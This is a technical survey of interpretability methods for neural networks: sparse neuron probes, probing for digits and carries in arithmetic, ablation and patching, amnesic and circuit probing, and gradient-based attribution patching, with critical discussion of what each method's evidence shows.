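All nine results are causes for concern because of correlated neurons. Suppose two neurons are identical and a probe needs a total weight of 1 on them. Weights of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) all have the same L1 penalty, so a small random variation in the data can determine which neuron the probe keeps. The L2 penalty is 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1) but 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so an L2 probe uses both neurons.

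The thresholds are rules of thumb, as Cavus and colleagues acknowledge, and the one for overlap is strict for small sets. If two selections of four neurons differ in one neuron, their overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. Sparse selections can be more stable than these. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) reports average overlaps of 0.76 for neurons that distinguish GPT-4's writing from human writing and 0.67 for those that distinguish GPT-2's. However, those selections had about 74 and 85 neurons and came from runs that shared much of their training data.

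Failing these tests also doesn't show that a neuron is unimportant. In the carry network, h₁ has a correlation of 0.86 with the unused h₃, so a probe that selected h₁ alone would fail the correlation test, even though ablation shows that the network depends on h₁. Failure is evidence that other neurons also carry the information, but it doesn't show which of the correlated neurons the model uses.

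Another diagnostic compares the effect of zeroing the selected neurons with the effect of zeroing random neurons from the same layers:

| Model and questions | Intact | Selected neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |

Both drops from the intact model are statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random ones. The evidence supports this only weakly, because the significance test compares removing the selected neurons with leaving the model intact, not with removing random neurons. Removing random neurons lowered trivia accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the selected neurons. Removing neurons that cause hallucinations should also make a model more accurate, but here accuracy fell. One possible reason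 is that the selection includes every neuron with a non-zero weight, so it can mix neurons more active on wrong answers with neurons more active on right ones. Cavus and colleagues did not test whether the ablation harmed the model's other abilities.

The last diagnostic checks whether different question sets lead to the same neurons. In Gemma, the trivia and biomedical selections shared four neurons, far more than chance would produce, but the web and biomedical selections shared none. The probe trained on web questions still worked well on biomedical ones, with an AUROC of 0.809, so two separate sets of neurons can evidently carry much the same information.

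*NeuroActiSep* (2026) found that selected neurons predicted hallucination better than random neurons from the same layers when the probe could use only a few, but a few hundred random neurons recovered much of the signal.

### What probes have found in arithmetic

Three studies have probed language models for the digits and carries involved in addition: *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025), *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) and *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). All three used full probes on the residual stream, so they show that a layer contains this information but do not identify individual neurons.

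| Study | Model | Main result | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and Geva | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | Base-10 digits of a number readable with 91% to 92% accuracy | Yes, in Llama at layer 3 |
| Yan | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Carries readable with nearly 100% accuracy by layer 19 | No |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Incoming carry readable with 97% accuracy at the last layer | Yes, at the last layer |

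**Digits in base 10.** Levy and Geva gave the models single numbers up to 2,000. For each digit they fitted a linear map from the residual stream to a point on a circle:

**P**·stream ≈ (cos(2π*t*/10), sin(2π*t*/10)), where *t* is the digit

They then tried other bases with the same method. Whole-number accuracy, which requires every digit to be right, was 0.67 to 0.72 in base 5 and at most 0.16 in the other small bases. Base 2 is at a disadvantage because it needs up to 11 digits. Probes that got each digit right 85% of the time, independently, would get the whole number right only 17% of the time. Bases 9 and 11 are fairer comparisons because, like base 10, they need up to four digits, and their accuracy was only 0.07 to 0.12.

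A probe for the whole value on a single circle almost always failed. But 2,000 points on a circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, while ten digits are 36 degrees apart. The failure therefore shows that the representation is imprecise, not that the model doesn't represent size.

To test whether Llama uses the digits, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversed the part of the stream that their probe reads for one digit. This should add 5 to the digit, modulo 10, so reversing the tens digit of 375 should give 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A random number would be correct 0.1% of the time. So the model makes some use of these directions, but they are far from fully explaining how it stores a number. Adding zero only requires copying, so the experiment doesn't show that the model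 uses these digits to add.

Yan trained a separate linear probe to detect carries at each of Llama's 32 layers, always at the last token of the prompt. The data for each column were 1,000 sums, balanced between carries and non-carries, with a fifth held out for testing. Accuracy began to rise around layer 14 and was close to 100% for all three columns by layer 19.

Yan interprets this rise as the stage at which the model processes carries. However, a linear probe could decode the same carries from the two input numbers. Attention has to bring those numbers to the last token at some point, so the rise could mark their arrival. Yan also found that probes could distinguish sums within a narrow range, such as 500 to 509, by layer 19. The answers within such a range lie in order along a line, so a linear probe could again compute the sum from the input numbers.

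Probes could reliably read the individual answer digits only after about layer 28. For the units and tens digits, this is better evidence of a completed computation, because no linear probe could read them from the inputs alone. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar difference. At the end of the prompt, full linear probes read carries well but could not reliably read the answer digit. Yan did not intervene on the model and describes the evidence as correlational.

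**Carries as a continuous quantity.** Wen and colleagues studied sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model does not store the carry as a whole number but estimates a "carry potential":

Φ = (sum of the next column to the right)/10 + (sum of the column after that)/100 + …

The true carry is Φ rounded down. If the next two columns sum to 14 and 11 and the rest are zero, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. If the model's estimate of Φ has a random error with standard deviation σ, then

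chance of a wrong carry ≈ *Q*(δ/σ) + *Q*((1 − δ)/σ)

where δ is the fractional part of Φ and *Q*(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. With the fitted σ of 0.05, the chance is about 16% at Φ = 1.95 and practically zero at 1.5. The model's actual off-by-one errors followed this pattern fairly closely (*R*² = 0.80). This evidence comes from the model's answers and doesn't depend on a probe.

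At the last layer, logistic probes read the incoming carry with 96.8% accuracy, the column sum modulo 10 with 98.6% and the correct answer digit with 94.9%. They read the digit the model wrote with 98.8% accuracy, which is unsurprising because the unembedding matrix reads it from the same layer. Wen and colleagues also used probes to correct the model. When the model's digit was inconsistent with the column sum and carry potential that the probes read, Wen and colleagues replaced it with the digit those readings implied, which raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. The last layer therefore contains information about the right answer that the model's output doesn't reflect, although the improvement came from the probe-based correction rather than from the model itself.

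Their intervention pushed the last layer's activations from the average for "digit 4, carry 1" towards the average for "digit 5, carry 2", and the model's answer changed from 4 to 5. Examples with Φ close to a whole number needed a smaller push, as the theory predicts. But the two averages differ in the answer digit as well as the carry, and only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after the last layer, so any large enough push towards states that produce a 5 should change the answer to 5. Satariyan and colleagues excluded the last layer of their multiplication model for the same reason.

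**Single neurons.** *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* comes closest to a one-neuron probe for addition. It ranks neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by how well each one predicts a property of the sum, using all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. It found a neuron in layer 21 for the units digit and one in layer 28 for the tens digit. The scores use each neuron's estimated contribution to the output instead of its activation, so they depend on whether the model uses the neuron as well as on what the neuron encodes. The unused h₃ in the carry network would therefore score no better than chance.

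## Arithmetic models tested with both probes and ablation

Researchers can check whether a network uses a quantity it encodes by probing for the quantity and then ablating or patching it in the same network. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand in which a unit held *i* + *j* but had no effect on the output. Darade and Thorat found a similar mismatch between what is encoded and what is used in trained transformers.

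### Extracting one digit of a number

Their networks had to report the digit at position *D* of a number *N* written in base *B*:

answer = ⌊*N* / *B*ᴰ⌋ mod *B*

The brackets mean rounding down. For *N* = 500, *B* = 7 and *D* = 2, the quotient 500/49 is about 10.2, which rounds down to 10, and 10 mod 7 is 3. A network could compute *B*ᴰ first, then the quotient, then the remainder.

Darade and Thorat trained three 10-layer transformers on numbers (*N*) up to 999 and bases (*B*) from 2 to 30. The models averaged 99.83% accuracy on pairs of *N* and *B* that were not in the training data. Each test prompt gives *N*, *B* and *D* in that order and ends with a marker, after which the network writes a two-digit answer.

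Linear regressions on the residual stream recovered every quantity in the formula. The last column shows how well a regression does with only *N*, *B* and *D* as inputs.

| Quantity | Where it is easiest to read | *R*² from the stream | *R*² from the raw numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *B*ᴰ | *D* token, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Quotient | *D* token, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | Second output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

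These results fit the staged method well, since the quantities appear in the right order and the answer appears where the network writes it. But probes could already recover much of this information from untrained networks with the same architecture. At the *D* token, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained networks' *R*² for the quotient and a perfect 1.

The 0.96 for the quotient is also weaker evidence than it seems. When *D* is 0, the quotient is *N* itself, which can be as large as 999, and at other positions it is usually small. Predicting *N* when *D* is 0 and zero otherwise requires no division, yet it gives an *R*² of about 0.97 over all the questions in the task. The result for *B*ᴰ is harder to dismiss, because *B*ᴰ ranges from 1 to 27,000 and depends heavily on both *B* and *D*.

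### What the output positions take from the *D* token

To test whether the network uses these quantities, Darade and Thorat stopped the output positions from attending to the *D* token and left all other attention in place. They blocked this attention in more and more layers, starting from either the first layer (0) or the last (9).

| Layers blocked, from the start | Accuracy | Layers blocked, from the end | Accuracy |
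|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83% | 4 to 9 | 99.75% |
| 0 and 1 | 73.08% | 2 to 9 | 91.04% |
| 0 to 2 | 55.85% | 1 to 9 | 35.06% |
| All | 32.06% | All | 32.06% |

The output positions evidently receive most of the information they use from the *D* token by layer 1. When they have no access to that token, accuracy is about 32%, which is probably close to the accuracy of guessing *D*, because most pairs of *N* and *B* have only three or four possible positions.

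The regressions recover the quotient best at the *D* token after layer 2, which is too late for attention in layers 0 and 1 to use it. But they also recover it fairly well from earlier layers, so the timing alone does not show what information attention moves from the token to the output positions.

Patching provides clearer evidence. In attention, each token has a key, which helps determine how much weight the token gets, and a value, which determines what it passes on. Darade and Thorat gave the output positions the *D* token's keys and values from another prompt, the donor, without changing the *D* token's own stream. When they patched only layer 1, using donors with a different *D*, the three networks gave the donor's answer in 68% of cases on average, ranging from 43% to 81% by network.

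When they patched all the layers, the answer followed the donor's *D* in 99.84% of cases and never its *N* or *B*.

The effect of *D* was expected. *N* and *B* come before *D* in these prompts, and a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the output positions can get information about *D* only from the *D* token. The more informative result is that *N* and *B* had no effect, even though changing either usually changes the quotient.

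The training procedure may have discouraged the staged method. Darade and Thorat trained the networks on all six orders of *N*, *B* and *D*, and *D* is last in only two of them. In the other four, the *D* token comes before *N*, *B* or both, so it cannot hold the quotient, and the network needs another method. A network trained only on prompts with *D* last might divide at the *D* token.

### A circuit with no quotient at the *D* token

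Darade and Thorat also searched for a small set of attention links sufficient for the task. They worked backwards from the output positions, keeping a link if blocking it in the earliest layers lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points. They then searched for links feeding the tokens they had kept. The final circuit contained about 20% of the candidate links, counting each layer separately. With the others blocked, the networks still answered 93.40% of the test questions correctly.

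In this circuit, *N*, *B* and *D* travel to the output positions along separate links and meet only there. The *D* token receives nothing from *N* or *B*, so it cannot hold the quotient or even *B*ᴰ. The high accuracy is direct evidence that the network can answer most questions without either quantity at that token. The result was also stable across networks, since 17 of the 18 pairs of tokens linked in at least one network's circuit were linked in all three. A single five-layer network showed the same blocking and patching effects as the larger ones.

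The study covers one task and three main networks. Darade and Thorat say the search does not prove that the circuit is unique or as small as possible. The search could miss a route that has a backup, because blocking only one of the two might reduce accuracy only slightly. The network may still compute the quotient at the output positions, a possibility the patching experiment did not test.

A similar mismatch occurs outside arithmetic. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied networks that close nested brackets of many types. To choose the right closing bracket, a network must find the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, but removing the directions they used had almost no effect. Blocking attention to the most recent open bracket lowered accuracy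 by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random attention link lowered it by 1.4. The depth information may still have a use. Interventions on the vectors that determine where the attention head attends suggested that the head does draw on the directions the probes used.

### Amnesic probing

Researchers often test a probe's finding by deleting the direction it uses. If **w** is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

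**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **w**) **w**

Deleting the direction a probe reads stops that probe from working, but the activation may still contain the information. Suppose an activation is (*y*, *y*), where *y* is the carry, and the probe uses only the first entry. After deletion the activation is (0, *y*), and a new probe could read the carry just as well from the second entry. *Refit the Probe* gives a version of this example and shows that the problem is common. In 58 of 60 runs, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy after one direction was deleted.

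Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, had already proposed a more thorough method:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the quantity.
2. Delete the directions the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Run the rest of the network on the altered activations and measure the change in its answers.

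They added two controls. One deletes the same number of random directions to show how much damage any deletion of that size would do. The other gives the network the correct value of the deleted quantity and retrains the later part of the network to use it. If performance does not recover, the deletion must have removed something else as well.

Deleting one direction that encodes a quantity can lead to the opposite conclusion from deleting all of them. In the parity-tracking networks of *Refit the Probe*, deleting one direction lowered performance by at most 4.9%, so the quantity looked unused. In a four-layer transformer, deleting up to 100 of the 128 directions one after another removed about 95% of the network's advantage over guessing, while deleting the same number of random directions removed only 0.1% of it.

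Elazar and colleagues studied grammar in BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before they deleted anything.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions deleted | BERT's accuracy afterwards | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (broad) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
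| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could detect where phrases start, but deleting this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of deletion, although six is a small sample. The top row shows why the random control is essential, since deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations would severely damage the model whatever they contained.

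Newer methods are designed to delete less. LEACE removes everything that a linear probe could use while changing the activations as little as possible. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared LEACE and the simpler mean projection with the original procedure. In two of three cases, deleting random directions did more damage than the original procedure, which therefore gave no evidence that the model used the property. Random deletion did not do more damage than either newer method.

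### Circuit probing

Amnesic probing shows whether a network needs some information but does not identify the weights that compute it. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, tried to do both with one method:

1. Choose a variable and one attention layer or MLP, and freeze the model's weights.
2. Attach an adjustable mask to the columns of that layer's weight matrices. A mask value of 1 keeps a column and 0 removes it.
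3. Adjust the mask so that the layer's outputs form clusters, one for each value of the variable.
4. Gradually push every mask value to 0 or 1. The columns with 1 are the proposed circuit.
5. Test the circuit by giving it new inputs and checking whether each output lies closest to an example with the same value of the variable.
6. Reverse the mask, so that it removes the circuit and keeps everything else, and measure the whole model's accuracy.

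The third step minimises a loss of roughly this form:

loss = −average of (similarity to outputs with the same value / similarity to all other outputs) + λ × (number of columns kept)

The average is over inputs, and the similarities are summed over the other inputs in the batch. The first term rewards tight, separate clusters, and the second favours small circuits.

The first five steps of the procedure form a probe, and the sixth is an ablation. An ordinary probe learns new weights, so it can do some of the computation itself. This is less likely with the mask, which can only switch off weights the model already has.

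### Two ways to compute a difference of squares

Lepori and colleagues first tested the method on a one-layer transformer that computes *a*² − *b*² modulo 113. The model could square both numbers and subtract, or use the identity *a*² − *b*² = (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*). They looked in the attention layer for the intermediate variables of both calculations.

| Test | *a*² | −*b*² | *a* + *b* | *a* − *b* |
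|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe accuracy | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nonlinear probe accuracy | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Circuit probing accuracy | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Model accuracy without the circuit | 0.8% | 0.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Model accuracy after amnesic probing | 1.8% | 1.8% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| Predicted answer after patching | 98% | 99% | 1% | 1% |

Nearly all of these results favour squaring. For *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, circuit probing found an empty circuit, so there was nothing to ablate.

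The ordinary probes do not prove much by themselves. Since *a*² depends only on *a*, a probe could compute it from a layer that had merely copied *a*. Lepori and colleagues' test of circuit probing provides better evidence. Nearly every square modulo 113 comes from two numbers (5² and 108² both give 25, for example). The test uses just one example for each square, so a layer that had only copied the numbers would score about 50%. The circuit's 99% accuracy means that it produces similar outputs for 5 and 108, as squaring would.

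Each circuit contains about 53% of the parameters, and removing any half of the layer might reduce the model to guessing. Lepori and colleagues do not test this by removing a random set of the same size, so their ablation result is less convincing than their patching result. When they used distributed alignment search, the method that Feucht and colleagues used on language models, to replace *a*² with its value from another input, the model gave the answer for the new square in 98% of cases.

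Amnesic probing caused damage even when the linear probe found nothing to erase. This may be because *a* + *b* takes 113 values, so erasing it could remove up to 112 of the residual stream's 128 dimensions.

Further training gave independent evidence of squaring. The trained model learned to compute *a*² faster than a new model did, but it learned *a* + *b* more slowly.

### Shared and separate variables

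The second experiment used a model that performs two tasks. Its input is a token naming the task, followed by three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. Task 1 depends on *a* mod 29 and *b* mod 31, while task 2 depends on *a* mod 29 and *c* mod 23.

Linear probes and circuit probing found the two variables that each task needs, but not the third. A nonlinear probe reliably found all three. Some information about the irrelevant number therefore reaches the position where the model answers, but extracting it takes further computation. A researcher with only the nonlinear probe might have concluded that the model computes *c* mod 23 during task 1.

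Lepori and colleagues then removed the variables and measured accuracy on both tasks:

| Variable removed | Circuit ablated: task 1 | Circuit ablated: task 2 | Amnesic probing: task 1 | Amnesic probing: task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* mod 29, found on task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| *a* mod 29, found on task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| *b* mod 31, needed only for task 1 | 3.2% | 28.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
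| *c* mod 23, needed only for task 2 | 48% | 4.8% | 3.7% | 4.5% |

Ablating the circuit for *a* ruins performance on both tasks, even when the circuit was found using only one of them. This suggests that both tasks use the same weights for *a*. The circuits for *b* and *c* are more task-specific, since removing one that was found on one task leaves some ability on the other. Amnesic probing does not reveal this difference because every deletion ruins performance on both tasks.

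The separation is only partial, because 28% and 48% are still large losses on tasks that do not need the removed variable. Lepori and colleagues also chose where to ablate after comparing the two circuits. The circuits overlapped almost completely in the attention layer's output weights, so they removed only the parts in its input weights, where the circuits mostly differed. They again report no random control, although they included one in a later experiment on grammar in GPT-2 small, where removing random sets of the same size had no harmful effect.

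### A circuit for a variable that the model does not need

In a third model, which computes *a*² + *b* modulo 113, Lepori and colleagues searched for *b*², which has no role in the task. Linear and nonlinear probes still decoded it with 100% accuracy, because it can be computed from *b*. Circuit probing scored 54.9%, little better than the 50% expected from a layer that only copies *b*.

Ablation would have been misleading here, because removing the proposed circuit destroyed the model's performance even though the circuit did not compute *b*². Amnesic probing also lowered accuracy, because deleting all information about *b*² removes much of the information about *b*, which the model needs. Only patching led to the right conclusion, with no sign at any stage of training that the model uses *b*².

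The same model learned its task by grokking, and the methods gave different results for when *a*² appeared. Linear probes could read it almost from the start. Circuit probing accuracy rose gradually and passed 90% before epoch 10,000, while the model's accuracy on new questions became nearly perfect only around epoch 17,500. Nanda and colleagues found a similar delay between the formation of a circuit and the jump in test accuracy, but they had to work out the whole algorithm first, whereas circuit probing required only a guess about one intermediate variable.

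### Interpreting a disagreement

When a probe finds a quantity but an ablation has no effect, the network may not use that quantity, or the ablation may have removed a copy the network doesn't use. In the carry network, for example, ablating h₃ changes nothing because the network takes the carry from h₁.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports an unresolved case in two versions of Olmo-3-7B. At the end of the prompt, probes predicted the carry into a column with 71% and 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Moving an activation along the probe's direction, towards the average for the opposite carry, had no more effect on the answer than equally large moves in random directions. Patching eight tokens just before the model wrote out its calculation for the column never produced the predicted answer in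 64 attempts. Distributed alignment search produced it in 1.6% and 12.5% of cases.

According to the paper, these failures do not show that the models ignore the carry. The probes were trained on at most 192 sums, very few for a stream with 4,096 entries, so their directions may have been poor. The models also wrote out their working, so they could still read the written carry at later tokens after a few activations were changed. In one version, hiding only the sentence that applied a carry disrupted the answer hardly more than hiding a random sentence. Hiding the sentence before it as well disrupted the answer more than hiding a random pair.

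A network can also depend on a component that a probe can read little from. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes this in vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, the tokens for parts of the image containing objects influenced the count, although probes could not read the total from them very well. In the final layers, probes could read the total from the same tokens, but the tokens no longer influenced the answer. The middle-layer result makes sense if each token represents its own object and later layers add them up. Similarly, in column addition, a head that supplies one digit could affect the answer without encoding the whole answer, so a probe for the whole answer would fail.

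Agreement is most convincing when the intervention changes the answer in a specific, predicted way, as patching in another square did.

### Probing first, then ablating

Probes help researchers choose what to test. In the base-digit task, probe results suggested that the *D* token might pass on a quotient. If it did, changing *N* or *B* at that token should change the answer, so patching could refute that specific claim. Blocking attention alone would have shown only that the *D* token matters.

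A probe can also filter out misleading ablation results, such as the damage from removing the false circuit for *b*². This works only if the probe can fail to find a variable, so an expressive probe that finds every variable doesn't help.

Researchers who start with probes may never test anything the probes missed. Darade and Thorat reduced this risk by searching all the attention links between tokens, including those no probe had singled out.

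Most of the probes in these experiments used the full residual stream, while circuit probing selected a subset of a layer's weights. None was a sparse probe of the kind Gurnee and colleagues introduced. Like other probes, a sparse probe can show that a model encodes a variable without showing that the model uses it. If ablating the neurons selected by a sparse probe has no effect, the result is even harder to interpret, because the redundant neurons that the probe left out are still in place.

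The closest arithmetic examples are Kruthoff's carry neurons and the digit neurons of Baeumel and colleagues. Both studies scored neurons one at a time to propose a set, then tested it with an intervention. But the selected sets covered more than half of a typical layer, so it is still unclear whether a probe limited to a handful of neurons would find enough of an arithmetic circuit for an ablation to confirm.

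## How Jacobian analysis works

Researchers often use the Jacobian to estimate the effect of ablation quickly. A derivative describes only the effect of a tiny change, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how close to linear the network's response stays as the intervention gets larger.

### Defining and computing the Jacobian

Take any two points in a network, such as the residual stream after layer 3 and the logits. Let **u** be the vector at the earlier point and **v** the vector at the later one. The Jacobian *J* has one row for each entry of **v** and one column for each entry of **u**:

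*J*ᵢⱼ = ∂*v*ᵢ/∂*u*ⱼ

Each column of the Jacobian *J* describes how every entry of the later vector **v** responds to a small change in one entry of the earlier vector **u**. If **u** changes by a small vector **δ**, **v** changes by about *J* **δ**.

The chain rule builds this matrix from smaller ones. If **u** determines **w** and **w** determines **v**, then

*J*(**u** → **v**) = *J*(**w** → **v**) *J*(**u** → **w**)

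A transformer layer adds its output to the stream, so the Jacobian of one layer is *I* + *A*, where *I* is the identity matrix and *A* is the Jacobian of the layer's output with respect to its input. For two layers in a row,

(*I* + *A*₂)(*I* + *A*₁) = *I* + *A*₁ + *A*₂ + *A*₂*A*₁

Each term on the right corresponds to one route a change can take: past both layers, through only the first, through only the second, or through both. If the stream were a single number with *A*₁ = 0.5 and *A*₂ = −0.2, the total would be 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.2. A unit can therefore raise the answer's logit along one route and lower it along another, which a researcher can see only by separating the routes.

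Software rarely needs to compute the full matrices. If the later quantity is a single score *F*, such as the logit of the correct answer, the Jacobian has only one row, the gradient ∇*F*. A backward pass starts at *F* and multiplies this row by each layer's Jacobian, from the last layer to the first. One pass gives the derivative of *F* with respect to every activation in the network. A full Jacobian between two residual streams with 4,096 entries each would take 4,096 backward passes, one for each row.

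Input-to-output Jacobians cover the whole computation. In a transformer, they are calculated from the embeddings because derivatives require small changes to the input, and there is no token between 4 and 5. Unit-to-logit Jacobians cover only the computation from the chosen units onward. The matrix that Nanda and colleagues used to convert 512 neuron activations into 113 logits is an example, and it is the same for every sum because that step of their model is linear. Most other Jacobians vary with the input. A Jacobian computed on 47 + 85 describes the model only near that input, and one averaged over many inputs may describe a response that doesn't occur on any of them.

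### From derivatives to ablation

Suppose an ablation replaces a unit's activation **h** with **h**₀. Write **δ** = **h**₀ − **h** for the change. A Taylor expansion gives

*F*(**h**₀) − *F*(**h**) = ∇*F* · **δ** + ½ **δ**ᵀ*H***δ** + remainder

The Hessian *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes. If we keep only the first term, we can estimate the ablation's effect without running it. For zero ablation, **δ** is −**h**, so the estimated change in the score is −∇*F* · **h**. For an output with many entries, the estimate is *J*(**h**₀ − **h**).

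The estimate is exact if the score is linear in **h**, and becomes less accurate as curvature grows. For example, if *F* = *h*² and we zero a unit whose activation is 3, the gradient is 6, so the estimated change is 6 × (−3) = −18. The true change is −9. The second-order Taylor term, ½ × 2 × (−3)² = 9, accounts for the difference.

The gradient also contains information that a single ablation does not. Its sign for each neuron shows whether a slightly higher activation would help or hurt the answer. For a vector such as the residual stream, the gradient gives the direction in which a small step raises the score fastest. Once we have the gradient, we can estimate the effect of any replacement value with one multiplication.

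### Attribution patching

Attribution patching applies this estimate to activation patching. For a component *c*, an original prompt *x* and a counterfactual prompt *x*′, Li and Subramani write it as

score(*c*) = (*a*_c(*x*′) − *a*_c(*x*)) · ∂*F*(*x*)/∂*a*_c

where *a*_c is the component's activation. The model runs once on each prompt, followed by one backward pass from the score on *x*. Every component's estimate is then a simple product. Exact patching of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small takes 144 extra runs for each pair of prompts, and edges are far more numerous than heads. As *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains, the cost of exact patching grows with the number of edges, while the gradient method needs only a small, constant number of passes.

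The estimates can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared them with exact patching for the edges of a model that completes Python documentation, and found an *R*² of only 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which is what we should expect from noisy estimates of the right overall size. The slope is the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation is √0.27, or 0.52, so the ratio is 0.531/0.52, or about 1. The estimates are therefore unreliable for individual edges but about the right size overall, whereas the paper takes the slope to mean that they are about twice too large. For a few extreme edges, the paper did trace the true effect along the path and found that the gradient overestimated it.

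Attention causes a particular problem. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, derives the derivative of a head's output **a** with respect to the normalised stream **u**ⱼ at an earlier token:

∂**a**/∂**u**ⱼ = *p*ⱼ*W*_V + *p*ⱼ(**v**ⱼ − **a**)(*W*_Kᵀ**q**)ᵀ/√*d*

Here *p*ⱼ is the attention weight on that token, **v**ⱼ is that token's value vector, **q** is the query from the current token, and *d* is the size of the head. *W*_V and *W*_K are the matrices that produce values and keys. The term with *W*_V covers changes in what the token passes on, and the other term covers changes in how much attention it receives.

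When a head gives a token almost no attention, *p*ⱼ is close to 0 and so are both terms. When the head attends almost entirely to that token, **a** is nearly equal to **v**ⱼ, so the attention term is again close to 0. Judging by the derivative, the head's attention can't move, although a patch that replaced the keys might move all of it to another token. A head that retrieves one digit for an addition may well attend this sharply.

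*AtP* (2024) addresses this by recomputing the attention weights exactly when patching queries or keys, and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. It also randomly drops parts of the backward pass to keep a unit's positive and negative effects from nearly cancelling. To look for important units that still score low, it patches random groups of low-scoring units and uses the results to bound what the estimates could have missed.

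### Integrated gradients

Attribution patching also fails under saturation. If we patch the sum in the carry network from 15 to 5, the estimated change in *c* is zero, but *c* actually falls from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients repairs this by averaging the gradient along the path between the two values:

*F*(**h**₀) − *F*(**h**) = ∫₀¹ ∇*F*(**h** + *t***δ**) · **δ** d*t*

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus, so there is no error if only **h** changes and we compute the integral exactly. Between 15 and 5, the slope of *c* is 1 from 10 to 9 and 0 elsewhere. The average slope is 0.1, which gives the correct change in *c*, 0.1 × (−10) = −1.

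In practice we can only sample the gradient at some points along the path. If we divide the path into ten equal steps and take the gradient at the middle of each, one sample is at 9.5 and the estimate is exact. With four steps, the samples are at 13.75, 11.25, 8.75 and 6.25. None of them is on the slope, so the estimate is 0 again.

The method saves compute by moving everything at once. Doing it separately for each unit would be pointless, because a single exact patch takes less compute than several gradients. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced a version for edges that moves the input embeddings gradually from one prompt to the other and collects gradients for all edges at every step. With *m* steps, it takes about *m* times as long as attribution patching, regardless of the number of edges.

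Moving everything at once also changes what the scores mean. Suppose two units *u* and *v* fall from 1 to 0 together. We can write a logical AND as *uv* and a logical OR as *u* + *v* − *uv*:

| Output | Exact removal of *u* alone | Gradient estimate | Integrated gradients, both moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| *uv* (AND) | −1 | −1 | −½ |
| *u* + *v* − *uv* (OR) | 0 | 0 | −½ |

For the OR, which describes two redundant copies of a circuit, ablation and the ordinary gradient both give *u* a score of zero. Integrated gradients gives each copy half the credit, so it detects both. The scores would be the same if both units were necessary, but a researcher could distinguish the two cases by ablating the units separately and then together.

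### Correcting for curvature

Another repair is to keep the second term of the Taylor expansion. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compute it with one additional backward pass, without ever building the full Hessian. They also use it as a warning:

reliability score = |**δ**ᵀ*H***δ**| / (2 |∇*F* · **δ**|)

A score near 0 means the gradient estimate is probably reliable, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the squaring example, the score is 18/(2 × 18) = 0.5, and the error is half of the estimate. Zhang and Wang suggest screening every component with attribution patching and correcting only those with high scores. For large patches, they split the change into *K* steps and correct each one, which shrinks the bound on the remaining error in proportion to 1/*K*². On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. They estimate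 that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task on a model of that size.

They also show that we cannot judge the error from the patched neuron alone. Its activation function may be nearly linear while later layers respond nonlinearly to its output. In the three model families where they measured this, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). A correction that used only the neuron's own curvature gave errors of more than 750%, worse than no correction.

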